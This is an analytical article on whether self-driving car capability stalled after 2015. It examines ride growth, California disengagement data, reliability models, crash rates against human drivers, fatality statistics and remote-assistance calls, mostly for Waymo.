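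Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas in vehicles with no driver's seat and no employee aboard. It began charging for rides on 10 August 2026. Passengers could board only at certain pickup points, which made the task easier than Waymo's because Zoox could choose places where stopping was simple.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all sell rides with only passengers in the car in parts of some large cities. They still put a safety operator aboard in some places where they are starting out or where local rules require one. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, which put the largest Chinese service on the same order of size as Waymo's at the time. Several companies in two countries had thus operated without a safety driver, so the ability did not depend on one company's unusual patience or on driving conditions in Phoenix.

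### Does growth in rides measure capability?

Waymo's 4,000 cars give 500,000 rides a week, or about 125 per car, which is 18 a day. At that rate, the 20,000 cars it plans to have could give five times as many rides with no change in the software. DiMauro reports that a $5 billion loan would fund part of the plan.

The number of rides can also grow without the cars learning any new driving skill, because more people are allowed to book them. In 2025 Waymo began offering accounts in Phoenix to teenagers aged 13 to 17, who can travel alone if a parent agrees. It extended these accounts to Nashville in September 2026 and then, as Infobae reports, to six more cities.

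Permits have a similar effect, although a permit by itself doesn't provide any rides. On 20 August 2026 Nevada authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in the county around Las Vegas within a year, and Waymo and a company linked to Uber to run up to 1,000 each. Waymo then opened with a few dozen. More than 100,000 people had asked to join its waiting list, according to Clubic, so neither the permit nor a lack of demand can have kept the fleet so small. In California, by contrast, the rise in empty miles suggests that Waymo had more cars than it could fill for part of 2026.

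A fall in rides is also a poor measure of lost ability. Rides fell 9% between June and August, but the software did not get 9% worse. The dip was still partly related to capability, since Waymo had stopped using motorways because its cars handled construction zones badly, and some customers will take another taxi if a robotaxi cannot make the trip they want. Ride counts therefore depend on what the cars can do, but also on money, permits and demand.

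The number of cities Waymo serves is stronger evidence of progress than the number of rides. A company can double its rides in San Francisco by buying cars, but to open in Nashville it needs a system that can handle that city's junction layouts, road markings, emergency vehicles and driving habits. Waymo still maps the streets first and tests with specialists at the wheel, much as Google did in 2010. But it could not have gone from six areas to 15 between February and September 2026 if every new city had required as much engineering as the first, so most of what the cars had learned in Phoenix and San Francisco must have carried over.

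That is better evidence of progress than the ride count, but Waymo chose the cities. Ten of the 15 are in California, Texas and Florida. None is in the Northeast or the Midwest, and only Denver has a hard winter. A company that wants to grow quickly will go first where the roads are wide, the weather is mild and the state government is friendly, so nine openings in one year are weak evidence of how Waymo would do in a Boston winter. London and Tokyo, where Waymo also plans to operate, would be a stronger test, partly because its cars would have to drive on the left.

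The best measure of what driverless cars have learned is the range of conditions in which they drive with nobody at the wheel. In October 2015, Google's cars had done this on only one ride, in Austin. By late 2026, driverless cars were operating on suburban streets, in a dense and hilly city at all hours, and in 15 metropolitan areas with quite different roads. They had also been driving on motorways for about a year, with one interruption. They had no comparable record of public service in heavy snow.

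### Was deployment flat?

The deployment of self-driving cars changed little from 2015 to 2022, then grew from 2023 to 2026. In 2025 some people still claimed, wrongly, that it was about where it had been five or ten years earlier.

At the beginning of 2015, no member of the public could hail a driverless car. By the end of 2022, people could do so in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, and Cruise had just started a small service elsewhere. Starting even a small service was a large engineering step, but the number of people using these cars stayed at zero for almost six years and was still tiny after eight. "Almost flat" fairly describes deployment in that period but not ability, because over the same years the cars went from a single passenger ride without a test driver to regular driverless trips through San Francisco.

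The claim that progress has slowed is wrong for the years after 2022 on every measure except one. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and Hong reports that it had given just over 20 million in total by February 2026. About three quarters of those rides therefore took place in 2025, when people were still calling deployment flat. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, and El Español reports that the total is growing by about 50 million miles each quarter.

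The exception is the share of all driving, which is still negligible, as is Waymo's share of all vehicles. Fast growth so far is also no reason to expect the same rate in future. In California, where Waymo has most of its cars, the quarterly total had just fallen, partly because its cars could not yet drive safely on one kind of road.

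## Do test drivers' interventions show a slowdown?

California's disengagement reports come closer than ride counts to measuring how often self-driving cars failed. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology. If progress slowed after 2015, the distance test cars drove between disengagements should have grown by a smaller factor each year than it had before.

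### What companies had to report

California introduced these reports in 2014 and dropped them in 2026. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required every company with a testing permit to file one by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November, though a company's first report could cover a longer period. Each report gave the number of miles every test car had driven itself on public roads each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it.

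A disengagement counted if the technology detected its own failure, or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. The report did not have to include times when a driver took the wheel to give a smoother ride.

This definition left a lot to each company's judgement. Waymo (2016) wrote that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, and it reported 124 of these for the year to November 2016. After a driver took over, Waymo replayed the incident in a simulator to predict what the car and other road users would have done without the intervention, and used the result to decide which takeovers mattered for safety. A stricter standard or a different simulator would have changed the total, even if the cars had driven the same way.

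Companies could also leave out whole categories of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists exclusions for driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation or with any system below SAE Level 3. The reports also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, so they never covered Waymo's commercial robotaxi service.

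### Google's and Waymo's figures

The table joins Google's reports to Waymo's, and each year in it runs to the end of November.

| Year | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Factor gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 | – |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | 4.1 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | about 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | 2.0 |
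| 2019 | about 1.5 million | about 115 | about 13,000 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | about 0.6 million | 21 | about 30,000 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | 0.26 |

The first two rows come from Waymo's 2016 filing, and the 2017 counts come from Insurance Journal (2018). Waymo (2019) announced the 2018 rate and the approximate mileage. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) counted 224 Waymo disengagements in 2.71 million miles over 2018 and 2019 together, and the 2019 row is those totals minus the 2018 figures.

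A news report on techyes.pages.dev gives the rates for 2020 and 2021. It reports the 2021 rate as one disengagement per 7,200 miles, but also as 0.126 per 1,000 miles, which is about one per 7,900 miles.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a June 2026 preprint by Chen, Chu and colleagues, claims that cars drove about 30,000 to 60,000 miles per disengagement from 2020 to 2023. Waymo's 2020 figure is at the bottom of that range, but its 2021 figure is only about a quarter of the lower limit, so the range cannot describe Waymo's cars in all four years.

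The table ends before the reports stopped covering most of Waymo's driving in California. Waymo still reported 3,346,708 test miles in 2025. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Waymo's disengagement rate that year was better than in 2024.

### The same gain on two scales

A steady improvement can look like a slowdown if people measure it by the share of trips that go well. Suppose a car fails at random, once every m miles on average. The chance that it completes a trip of d miles without a failure is then

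P = e^(−d/m)

where e is about 2.718. Now let engineers make the car five times as reliable, and then do it again twice. The table shows what happens to trips of 10 miles. Its logarithms are to base 10, so that 100 miles has a logarithm of 2 and 1,000 miles a logarithm of 3.

| Miles per failure | Trips without a failure | Gain in percentage points | Logarithm of miles per failure | Gain in logarithm |
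|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | – | 2.0 | – |
| 500 | 98.0% | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 2,500 | 99.6% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 12,500 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

The percentage of successful trips rises steeply on a linear chart and then flattens just below 100%. For the same cars, miles per failure form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but would seem to accelerate on a linear one, with steps of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 miles.

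The right scale depends on the question. A passenger wondering whether tonight's trip will go well should look at the share of successful trips, and she would hardly notice the last improvement. A company that gives 500,000 such trips a week would notice it, because trips with a failure would fall from about 2,000 a week to about 400. To judge whether engineers are still reducing failures as quickly as before, a reader should use the logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal proportional changes.

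In Waymo's own figures, the size of the slowdown depends heavily on the scale used. If every disengagement had spoiled a trip, about 99.2% of 10-mile trips would have gone well in 2015, 99.8% in 2016 and 99.97% in 2020, a gain of 0.6 percentage points in the first year and less than 0.2 over the next four. Miles per disengagement rose about fourfold in the first year and almost sixfold over the next four. The slowdown therefore looks much smaller on a logarithmic scale, but some of it remains.

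### Did the yearly factor fall?

Progress would be steady if the factor stayed the same every year, even if the percentages hardly moved. If the factor fell, the slowdown would be real and not a result of the scale used.

Growth in miles per disengagement slowed after 2016. The figure rose 4.1-fold between the first two reports, or about 3.7-fold per year after adjusting for the extra two months in the first. From 2016 to 2019 it rose an average of about 1.4-fold per year. That average is about 1.6-fold if the series ends in 2020 and about 1.1-fold if it ends in 2021.

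Some of the ups and downs after 2016 could be chance. Waymo reported only 63 disengagements in 2017. If disengagements occur at random, the gain of 1.1 that year is compatible with anything from a decline of about 20% to an improvement of almost 50%. The same calculation for the first gain gives a range of about 3.4 to 5.1, so chance can't explain why that gain was so much larger than the later average.

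These figures still fit poorly with the claim that progress was fast until 2015 and slow afterwards. The fastest improvement in the series came between Google's first report, which began in the autumn of 2014, and its next, which ended in November 2016, so it came at the start of the supposedly slow period. There are no figures for 2009 to 2014 to compare it with.

Improvement also varied by the kind of failure. Waymo's 2016 filing separates failures that the car detected itself from takeovers by the driver. The detected failures included broken wires between the main and backup systems, strange readings from the sensors that measure position and acceleration, and problems with steering or brakes. These failures fell 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Driver takeovers needed for safe operation fell only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13.

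Most of the fourfold gain therefore came from fewer faults in the equipment and software, or from fewer alarms about them. A company needs reliable wiring and sensors before it can remove the driver. But a driver's decision to take over is better evidence of mistakes in traffic, and by that measure the cars became only about 1.2 times as good over the same year.

The total number of disengagements sets an upper limit on this second group in later years. By 2019, Waymo's total was down to about 0.077 per 1,000 miles, so its drivers' necessary takeovers must have fallen from 0.13 in 2016 to at most 0.077, an improvement by a factor of at least 1.2 a year. Measured to 2020 instead, the factor is at least 1.4 a year. If Waymo used the same standard throughout, the drivers' interventions show no slowdown between 2016 and 2020.

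The clearest pause looks like 2017, when Waymo's disengagement rate fell only from 0.20 to 0.18 per 1,000 miles, which Waymo (2018) described as "continued improvement". The causes changed more than the overall rate did. According to Waymo's 2016 filing and the 2017 breakdown in The Robot Report, disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies fell from 51 to 9, a drop of about two thirds per mile. Those attributed to hardware discrepancies rose from none to 13.

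In the same year, the rate of disengagements for unwanted manoeuvres, misperceived objects and wrong predictions of other road users rose by almost 30%. There were 56 such cases in 2016 and 40 in 2017, but the cars drove only a little more than half as far in 2017. With so few cases, the rise could be due to chance, but the counts show no evidence that the cars got better at handling traffic that year.

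The fall in miles per disengagement in 2021 is much too large to be chance. Waymo had 292 disengagements, compared with 21 the year before, while its mileage rose less than fourfold. Waymo attributed the increase to the introduction of a new vehicle. That is plausible, because new sensors in new positions give the software different data. The change of vehicle also means that the series no longer covers the same cars doing the same task.

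Cruise, which began testing later than Google, reported 105 disengagements in 127,516 miles in 2017, or one every 1,214 miles, almost exactly Google's 2015 rate. A news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev gives 68 disengagements in 831,040 miles for 2019, or one every 12,221 miles. Subtracting the 2019 figures from the two-year totals in Hong and colleagues gives about 5,200 miles per disengagement for 2018. Cruise's miles per disengagement therefore rose about 4.3-fold from 2017 to 2018 and 2.3-fold from 2018 to 2019.

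These gains came well after 2015, and Cruise tested in San Francisco. Large yearly gains seem to have depended on how long a company had worked on its system, rather than on the date. A new system probably has a few faults that occur often, and its engineers can fix those first. Cruise also hoped to launch a robotaxi service by the end of 2019, so it had a reason to want a low count of interventions. Its 2019 figure was almost as good as Waymo's, yet California withdrew Cruise's driverless permit in 2023 after a serious crash.

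### What statistical models can tell

Hong and colleagues used software-testing methods to study the cars of Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. They chose this period because companies had started to report the exact date of each disengagement, not just the month. Over the two years, Waymo's 123 cars averaged about 12,100 miles per disengagement and Cruise's 304 cars about 8,300. Pony.ai averaged about 4,400 miles and Zoox about 1,700, but both drove far fewer miles in total.

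Their model treats disengagements as random events whose rate can change over time. For car i on day t, the expected rate is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per 1,000 miles. If the technology improves, λ₀ falls. Separating the two matters because a car that drives twice as far should have twice as many disengagements even if its software is unchanged. Companies reported mileage by month, so the model has to assume that each car drove the same distance every day of a month.

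The researchers compared several possible shapes for λ₀. Two of them correspond closely to the dispute about a slowdown. In the Musa–Okumoto model, a standard one for software,

λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are positive numbers that the researchers estimate from the data. Turning the fraction over gives the miles per disengagement, in thousands:

1/λ₀(t) = 1/θ₂ + θ₁t

This is a straight line, so the cars gain the same number of miles between disengagements every year, and the factor by which they improve shrinks each year. A car that starts at 1,000 miles and gains 3,000 a year improves fourfold in the first year, 1.75-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third. In the Gompertz model, by contrast, the rate of disengagements eventually falls by the same factor in every period, which is steady progress on the logarithmic scale.

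Waymo's yearly figures up to 2019 look more like a straight line than growth by a constant factor. A line from 1,244 miles in 2015 to 13,000 in 2019 comes within about a quarter of the reported figure in each year between. Growth by a constant factor between the same two points, about 1.8 a year, would give only about 2,200 miles for 2016, less than half of what Waymo reported. This is evidence of a slowdown in the strict sense, though it depends heavily on the large gain in 2016.

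Adding 2020 removes most of the straight line's advantage, because the average distance between disengagements rose by about 17,000 miles that year, after rising by 2,000 the year before. But the 2020 figure is based on only 21 disengagements. If they occurred at random, the long-run average for such a year could be from about 13 to 32, which would put the true distance between roughly 20,000 and 50,000 miles. Neither model allows for a rise in the disengagement rate like the one in 2021, because in both the rate eventually only falls.

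Hong and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve built from many short pieces, so that they didn't have to choose its shape in advance. They tested whether some cars in a fleet had persistently more disengagements than others, which a fleet average would hide. These methods give more information than seven yearly averages can. But the data cover a two-year period entirely after 2015, so they can't show whether the cars had improved faster earlier.

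The earlier studies they review have similar limits, because each covers too few years to distinguish a slowing trend from a good first year. Lv and colleagues classified the causes reported in 2014 and 2015 and concluded that software problems and limitations were the most common. Merkel fitted curves to the totals for 2015 to 2017, and Banerjee and colleagues used linear regression on the data for 2016 and 2017.

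Several of these researchers related disengagements to total miles driven rather than the date, which makes sense if cars improve by encountering new situations. Waymo drove far less in California in 2017, which might have explained its small gain that year, but the slowdown also appears when progress is measured against total miles. From 2015 to 2016, Waymo's total reported miles in California rose 2.5-fold and its miles per disengagement rose 4.1-fold. From 2016 to 2019, the total rose almost fourfold and miles per disengagement rose only 2.5-fold. California's total is an imperfect measure of experience, since Waymo had already driven 2.3 million miles across all states by November 2016, more than twice its reported total in California.

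### Harder streets and missing cars

A company can change its disengagement rate by changing where it drives. In 2016, Waymo did most of its Californian testing on the suburban streets of Mountain View and neighbouring towns. By 2022 its testing had moved to harder places, including San Francisco.

Suppose a fleet drives only in suburbs and has one disengagement every 30,000 miles. The company then moves a tenth of its driving to crowded city streets, where the same cars have one every 1,000 miles. The fleet's average falls to about 7,700 miles per disengagement, even though the software is as good as before. These numbers are invented, but the fall is about as large as Waymo's in 2021. Nobody can say how much of Waymo's fall came from driving on harder streets, because the yearly totals don't separate them from easy ones.

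Nuro's reports for 2025 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Consumer Watchdog noted that Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, after 103 in 210,544 miles the year before, so its average distance between disengagements fell from about 2,000 miles to about 650. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi Nuro was preparing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Nuro's system may have become worse, but a company preparing a new vehicle for San Francisco would probably have more disengagements even if its engineers were making good progress.

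Companies also interpreted the rule differently, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic". An industry-wide average is therefore even less informative than one company's figures over time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements in 2016. Waymo drove more than 95% of the miles but had only 124 of the disengagements, so the other eight companies combined averaged fewer than 14 miles per disengagement. If one of those eight had stopped testing, the industry average would have improved even if no company's cars drove any better.

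Test drivers may also become slower to take over as they learn to trust the car. A driver who has seen it handle a hundred cyclists may wait a little longer at the next one, and if the car copes, there is no disengagement to report. The disengagement rate would then fall partly because drivers trusted the car more. Waymo told its drivers in 2016 to take control if they had any doubt, which works against this effect, but no published figure shows how closely they followed the instruction over the years. Growing trust would make later progress look faster than it was, which is the opposite of the effect of harder streets.

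Waymo wrote that its aim in testing was to collect as much data as possible while driving safely, not to minimise disengagements. A company that tests its cars in difficult situations should have more disengagements than one that avoids such situations, and it will probably learn more.

The largest problem after 2021 is that the disengagement reports no longer cover the best cars. Once Waymo was confident enough to sell driverless rides in an area, it no longer had to report disengagements for that service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together reported fewer than half as many test miles over roughly the same period. Those test miles were more likely to involve new software, new vehicles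 or new streets, so the disengagement rate could stay flat for years while the commercial service improved.

Total test mileage also changed abruptly. It fell from more than 9 million miles to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and nine companies left the programme. It returned to more than 9 million the following year, with nearly half of the miles driven without a safety driver. Juliussen's *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (2024) notes that companies' reports include few disengagements for driverless tests, because nobody in the car can take the wheel. Requests for remote assistance are a closer equivalent, but companies did not have to count those as disengagements.

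California stopped requiring disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV agreed with commenters who wanted to avoid overreporting routine events unrelated to safety. Companies must now report the distance they drive, certain system failures, hard braking during tests, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.

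The new reports on immobilisations and mileage also cover commercial robotaxis, unlike the old reports. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. The new figures may eventually show whether robotaxis are still improving, but they start too late for a comparison with 2015.

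## What do crashes and remote help show?

Without a safety driver there are no disengagements of the old kind to count, so evidence of a car's failures has to come from other sources, such as crashes and calls for remote assistance. Crashes show how often the driving went badly enough for the car to hit something or be hit, and the calls show how often it needed a person's help.

Crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive millions of miles before its crash rate is reliable. Waymo's American competitors publish little or no mileage data, so almost everything known about driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

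### An early baseline near Phoenix

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo, describes every contact between a Waymo car and another object over 6.1 million miles near Phoenix. The cars drove nearly all of these miles in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and only 65,000 without one.

Crash records leave out crashes that an operator prevented, so Waymo simulated what would have happened after each disengagement if the operator had not intervened, as it did for its reports to California. If the simulated car's path crossed another road user's, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulations.

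Of the 47 contacts, 18 were real and 29 were simulated. Sixteen were rear-end collisions, and in 15 of those the other vehicle hit the Waymo. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and in all eight another road user had made a mistake. In the only collision with no operator aboard the Waymo, another driver hit it from behind.

The paper compared the kinds of crash Waymo and human drivers had, not their crash rates. About 20% of human crashes on similar roads involved leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over, and Waymo had none of these. That is a good sign, but more than half of the contacts depend on Waymo's own model of how people react, and 65,000 miles are far too few to judge the cars without an operator. Waymo's later paper, *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* by Victor, Kusano and colleagues,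 found no reported injuries in the company's first million driverless miles.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on what counts as a crash. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) found one crash for every 42,017 test miles between 2014 and 2017, compared with about 500,000 miles for ordinary cars. Companies had to report damage of any amount, whereas human drivers seldom report a scratched bumper, so this twelvefold difference may overstate how much more often self-driving cars crashed. Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, counted only crashes that met the threshold for a police report. By that measure, the crash rate of Google's early cars was 64% lower than that of human drivers.

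In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a similar method for driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash descriptions that companies must send to federal regulators and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The study is a preprint, but it is the best independent evidence so far.

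Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the vehicle ahead. They were 40% less likely to be hit from behind, though that difference could be due to chance. The study includes only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's cars drive more or less safely around cyclists than people do.

Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

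Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentage reductions and number of crashes avoided. The intervals assume that crashes happen at random and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
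| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, which can be much larger. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of injury crashes that were not reported to the police, which raises the rate by about half. That adjustment accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix, but most of the difference remains in San Francisco, presumably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

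Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since crashes are more common on crowded streets. But Waymo's own crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is a tenth of its human benchmark and about half of the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people would not have reported. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers adjust the human figures.

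These results don't automatically apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to the federal regulator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were similarly underrepresented. The mix doesn't show which group crashes more often, but Waymo's own studies found that these types were among those it had reduced most.

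### Are the comparisons fair?

Critics object that Waymo drives only where it has chosen to, and Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had pointed to its use of roads mapped in advance. The human benchmarks partly account for this, because they come from the same areas and exclude motorways. But they don't adjust for time of day or weather, and a company can keep its cars off the road in a storm. Waymo's cars also seem to use slower streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. No one has mileage broken down by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for this.

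Waymo's cars are also newer than most, which seems to explain very little of their safety advantage, even though newer cars have better brakes and crash-avoidance systems. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's help, found 88% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers overall. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% fewer.

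Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and the company publishes the data outsiders need to repeat its calculations, but some people distrust the figures because they come from Waymo. The IIHS researchers did their own analysis of the crash reports and also found a large reduction. They had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which makes their crashes less likely to injure someone. Among the more serious crashes Jang studied, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of comparable human ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When he counted only driverless cars with people inside, the gap fell to about 22 points, so empty cars accounted for roughly 42% of the original gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are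 down by as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain the whole reduction.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Researchers don't know how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so they can't calculate a crash rate for them. To match Waymo's result in the IIHS study, though, such drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average.

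### Why deaths are hardest to measure

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are too rare to compare easily. Even crashes with either a serious or a fatal injury are rare. Over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a human driver would have been in about 1.2 of them, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo had none, but an average human driver would also have had about a 30% chance of having none.

The formula for trips without a failure also applies to fatal crashes. If they happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company must drive enough miles without a fatal crash for this chance to fall to 5%. That takes about 3/r miles, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a typical figure for American roads, the company would have to drive about 275 million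 miles without a death.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this figure well known in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. By November 2016, Google's project had covered less than 1% of it. Before the public began to use self-driving cars, test driving could not realistically prove that they caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

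At its recent pace, Waymo must have passed 275 million driverless miles in the summer of 2026. That distance is enough only if nobody has died, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash reports for any driverless company up to the end of 2024. Waymo's later totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether the number of deaths is still zero.

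The distance needed also depends on which human rate a researcher uses. In the IIHS study, which counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, human drivers on city streets were involved in 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six involvements. If Waymo had none or one, its rate would be significantly lower, but two would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

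Even 275 million miles without a death would only show that Waymo's death rate was below the human average. Waymo would need twice that distance, also without a death, to show that its rate was less than half the average. The miles would also come from many versions of the software, so they would be weak evidence of whether the latest version is better than the one before.

### What does a call for remote assistance mean?

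Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, an average of once every 206 miles, according to Hubbard. That is about 1,760 stops a day. Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in the state, so the average car needed help less than once a day.

Such a stop means that the car sent a question to remote staff, not that it crashed, nearly crashed or was driven remotely. It also isn't comparable with a disengagement under California's old rules, because a robotaxi may request help when nothing has failed and nobody is in danger. Comparing the 206 miles with the 13,000 miles per disengagement that Waymo reported for 2019 would wrongly suggest that the cars had become 60 times worse.

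The stops still matter because they show that the cars depend on people. The low crash rates reflect the work of both the software and the remote staff, and nobody has published what the software's crash rate would be without remote help. The number of stops also affects costs. If the number of stops per mile stays the same while the fleet's mileage grows fivefold, Waymo will have to handle five times as many calls.

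The rate was also 4.9 per 1,000 miles in the second quarter. The software may not have improved, or it may have improved while the driving got harder, because Waymo was preparing to serve a much larger area and cars probably need help more often on unfamiliar streets. However, a larger share of the miles were driven without passengers, which should have reduced the need for help because there were fewer pickups and drop-offs per mile. Stops per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove more miles for slightly fewer rides.

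Waymo also decides how uncertain the software must be before a car requests remote help. A more cautious setting would produce more requests and perhaps fewer crashes, even if the software interprets the road no better than before. Two quarters of data are too few to separate these causes, and there are no comparable public figures for 2015.

### Have crash rates improved?

The objections about roads and benchmarks matter less for measuring a trend than for comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, because a bias that affects the figures from two dates equally cancels out. The larger problem is finding comparable figures from different dates.

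The earliest useful record comes from Google's test cars. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* counts 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between October 2012 and August 2016, or 6.7 per million. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, or 6.0 per million miles. Both counts include very minor contacts. The similar rates could hide an improvement, because Google's cars had an engineer aboard who could prevent a crash, while Waymo's cars now drive alone through harder traffic. Fourteen crashes are too few to show whether the rate was falling faster before 2015 than after.

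The 2026 figure was the lowest of the seven quarters that California has published in this format. It was about 40% lower than in the previous quarter, when Waymo had 291 collisions in fewer miles. The rate per ride also fell, by about 29%, so the growth in empty miles doesn't explain all of the improvement. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single quarter isn't enough to show a trend.

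Self-driving cars' crash rate relative to human drivers has changed little. Compared with human drivers, the rate was 64% lower for Google's early cars with test drivers, 55% lower for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles and 68% lower in the latest IIHS study. The reduction in injury crashes has also changed little. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* covered those first 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023, and Jang gives the reduction over them as 80%. Waymo's figure was 82% in both December 2025 and June 2026. The methods differ, but over these years Waymo removed the test driver and moved into denser cities, so keeping a similar advantage over human drivers took considerable progress.

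Data from Phoenix allow a longer comparison. The 2020 paper's eight airbag crashes, five of them simulated, amount to about 1.3 per million miles, close to Waymo's current benchmark of 1.32 for human drivers there. Over all of Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix up to June 2026, the rate was 0.30. Taken at face value, the crash rate fell by a factor of about four, or roughly 1.3 per year. With only eight early crashes, the total improvement could be anywhere from about twofold to more than eightfold, and errors in the simulation could widen that range. Still, the comparison suggests that driving without human backup became substantially safer after 2019.

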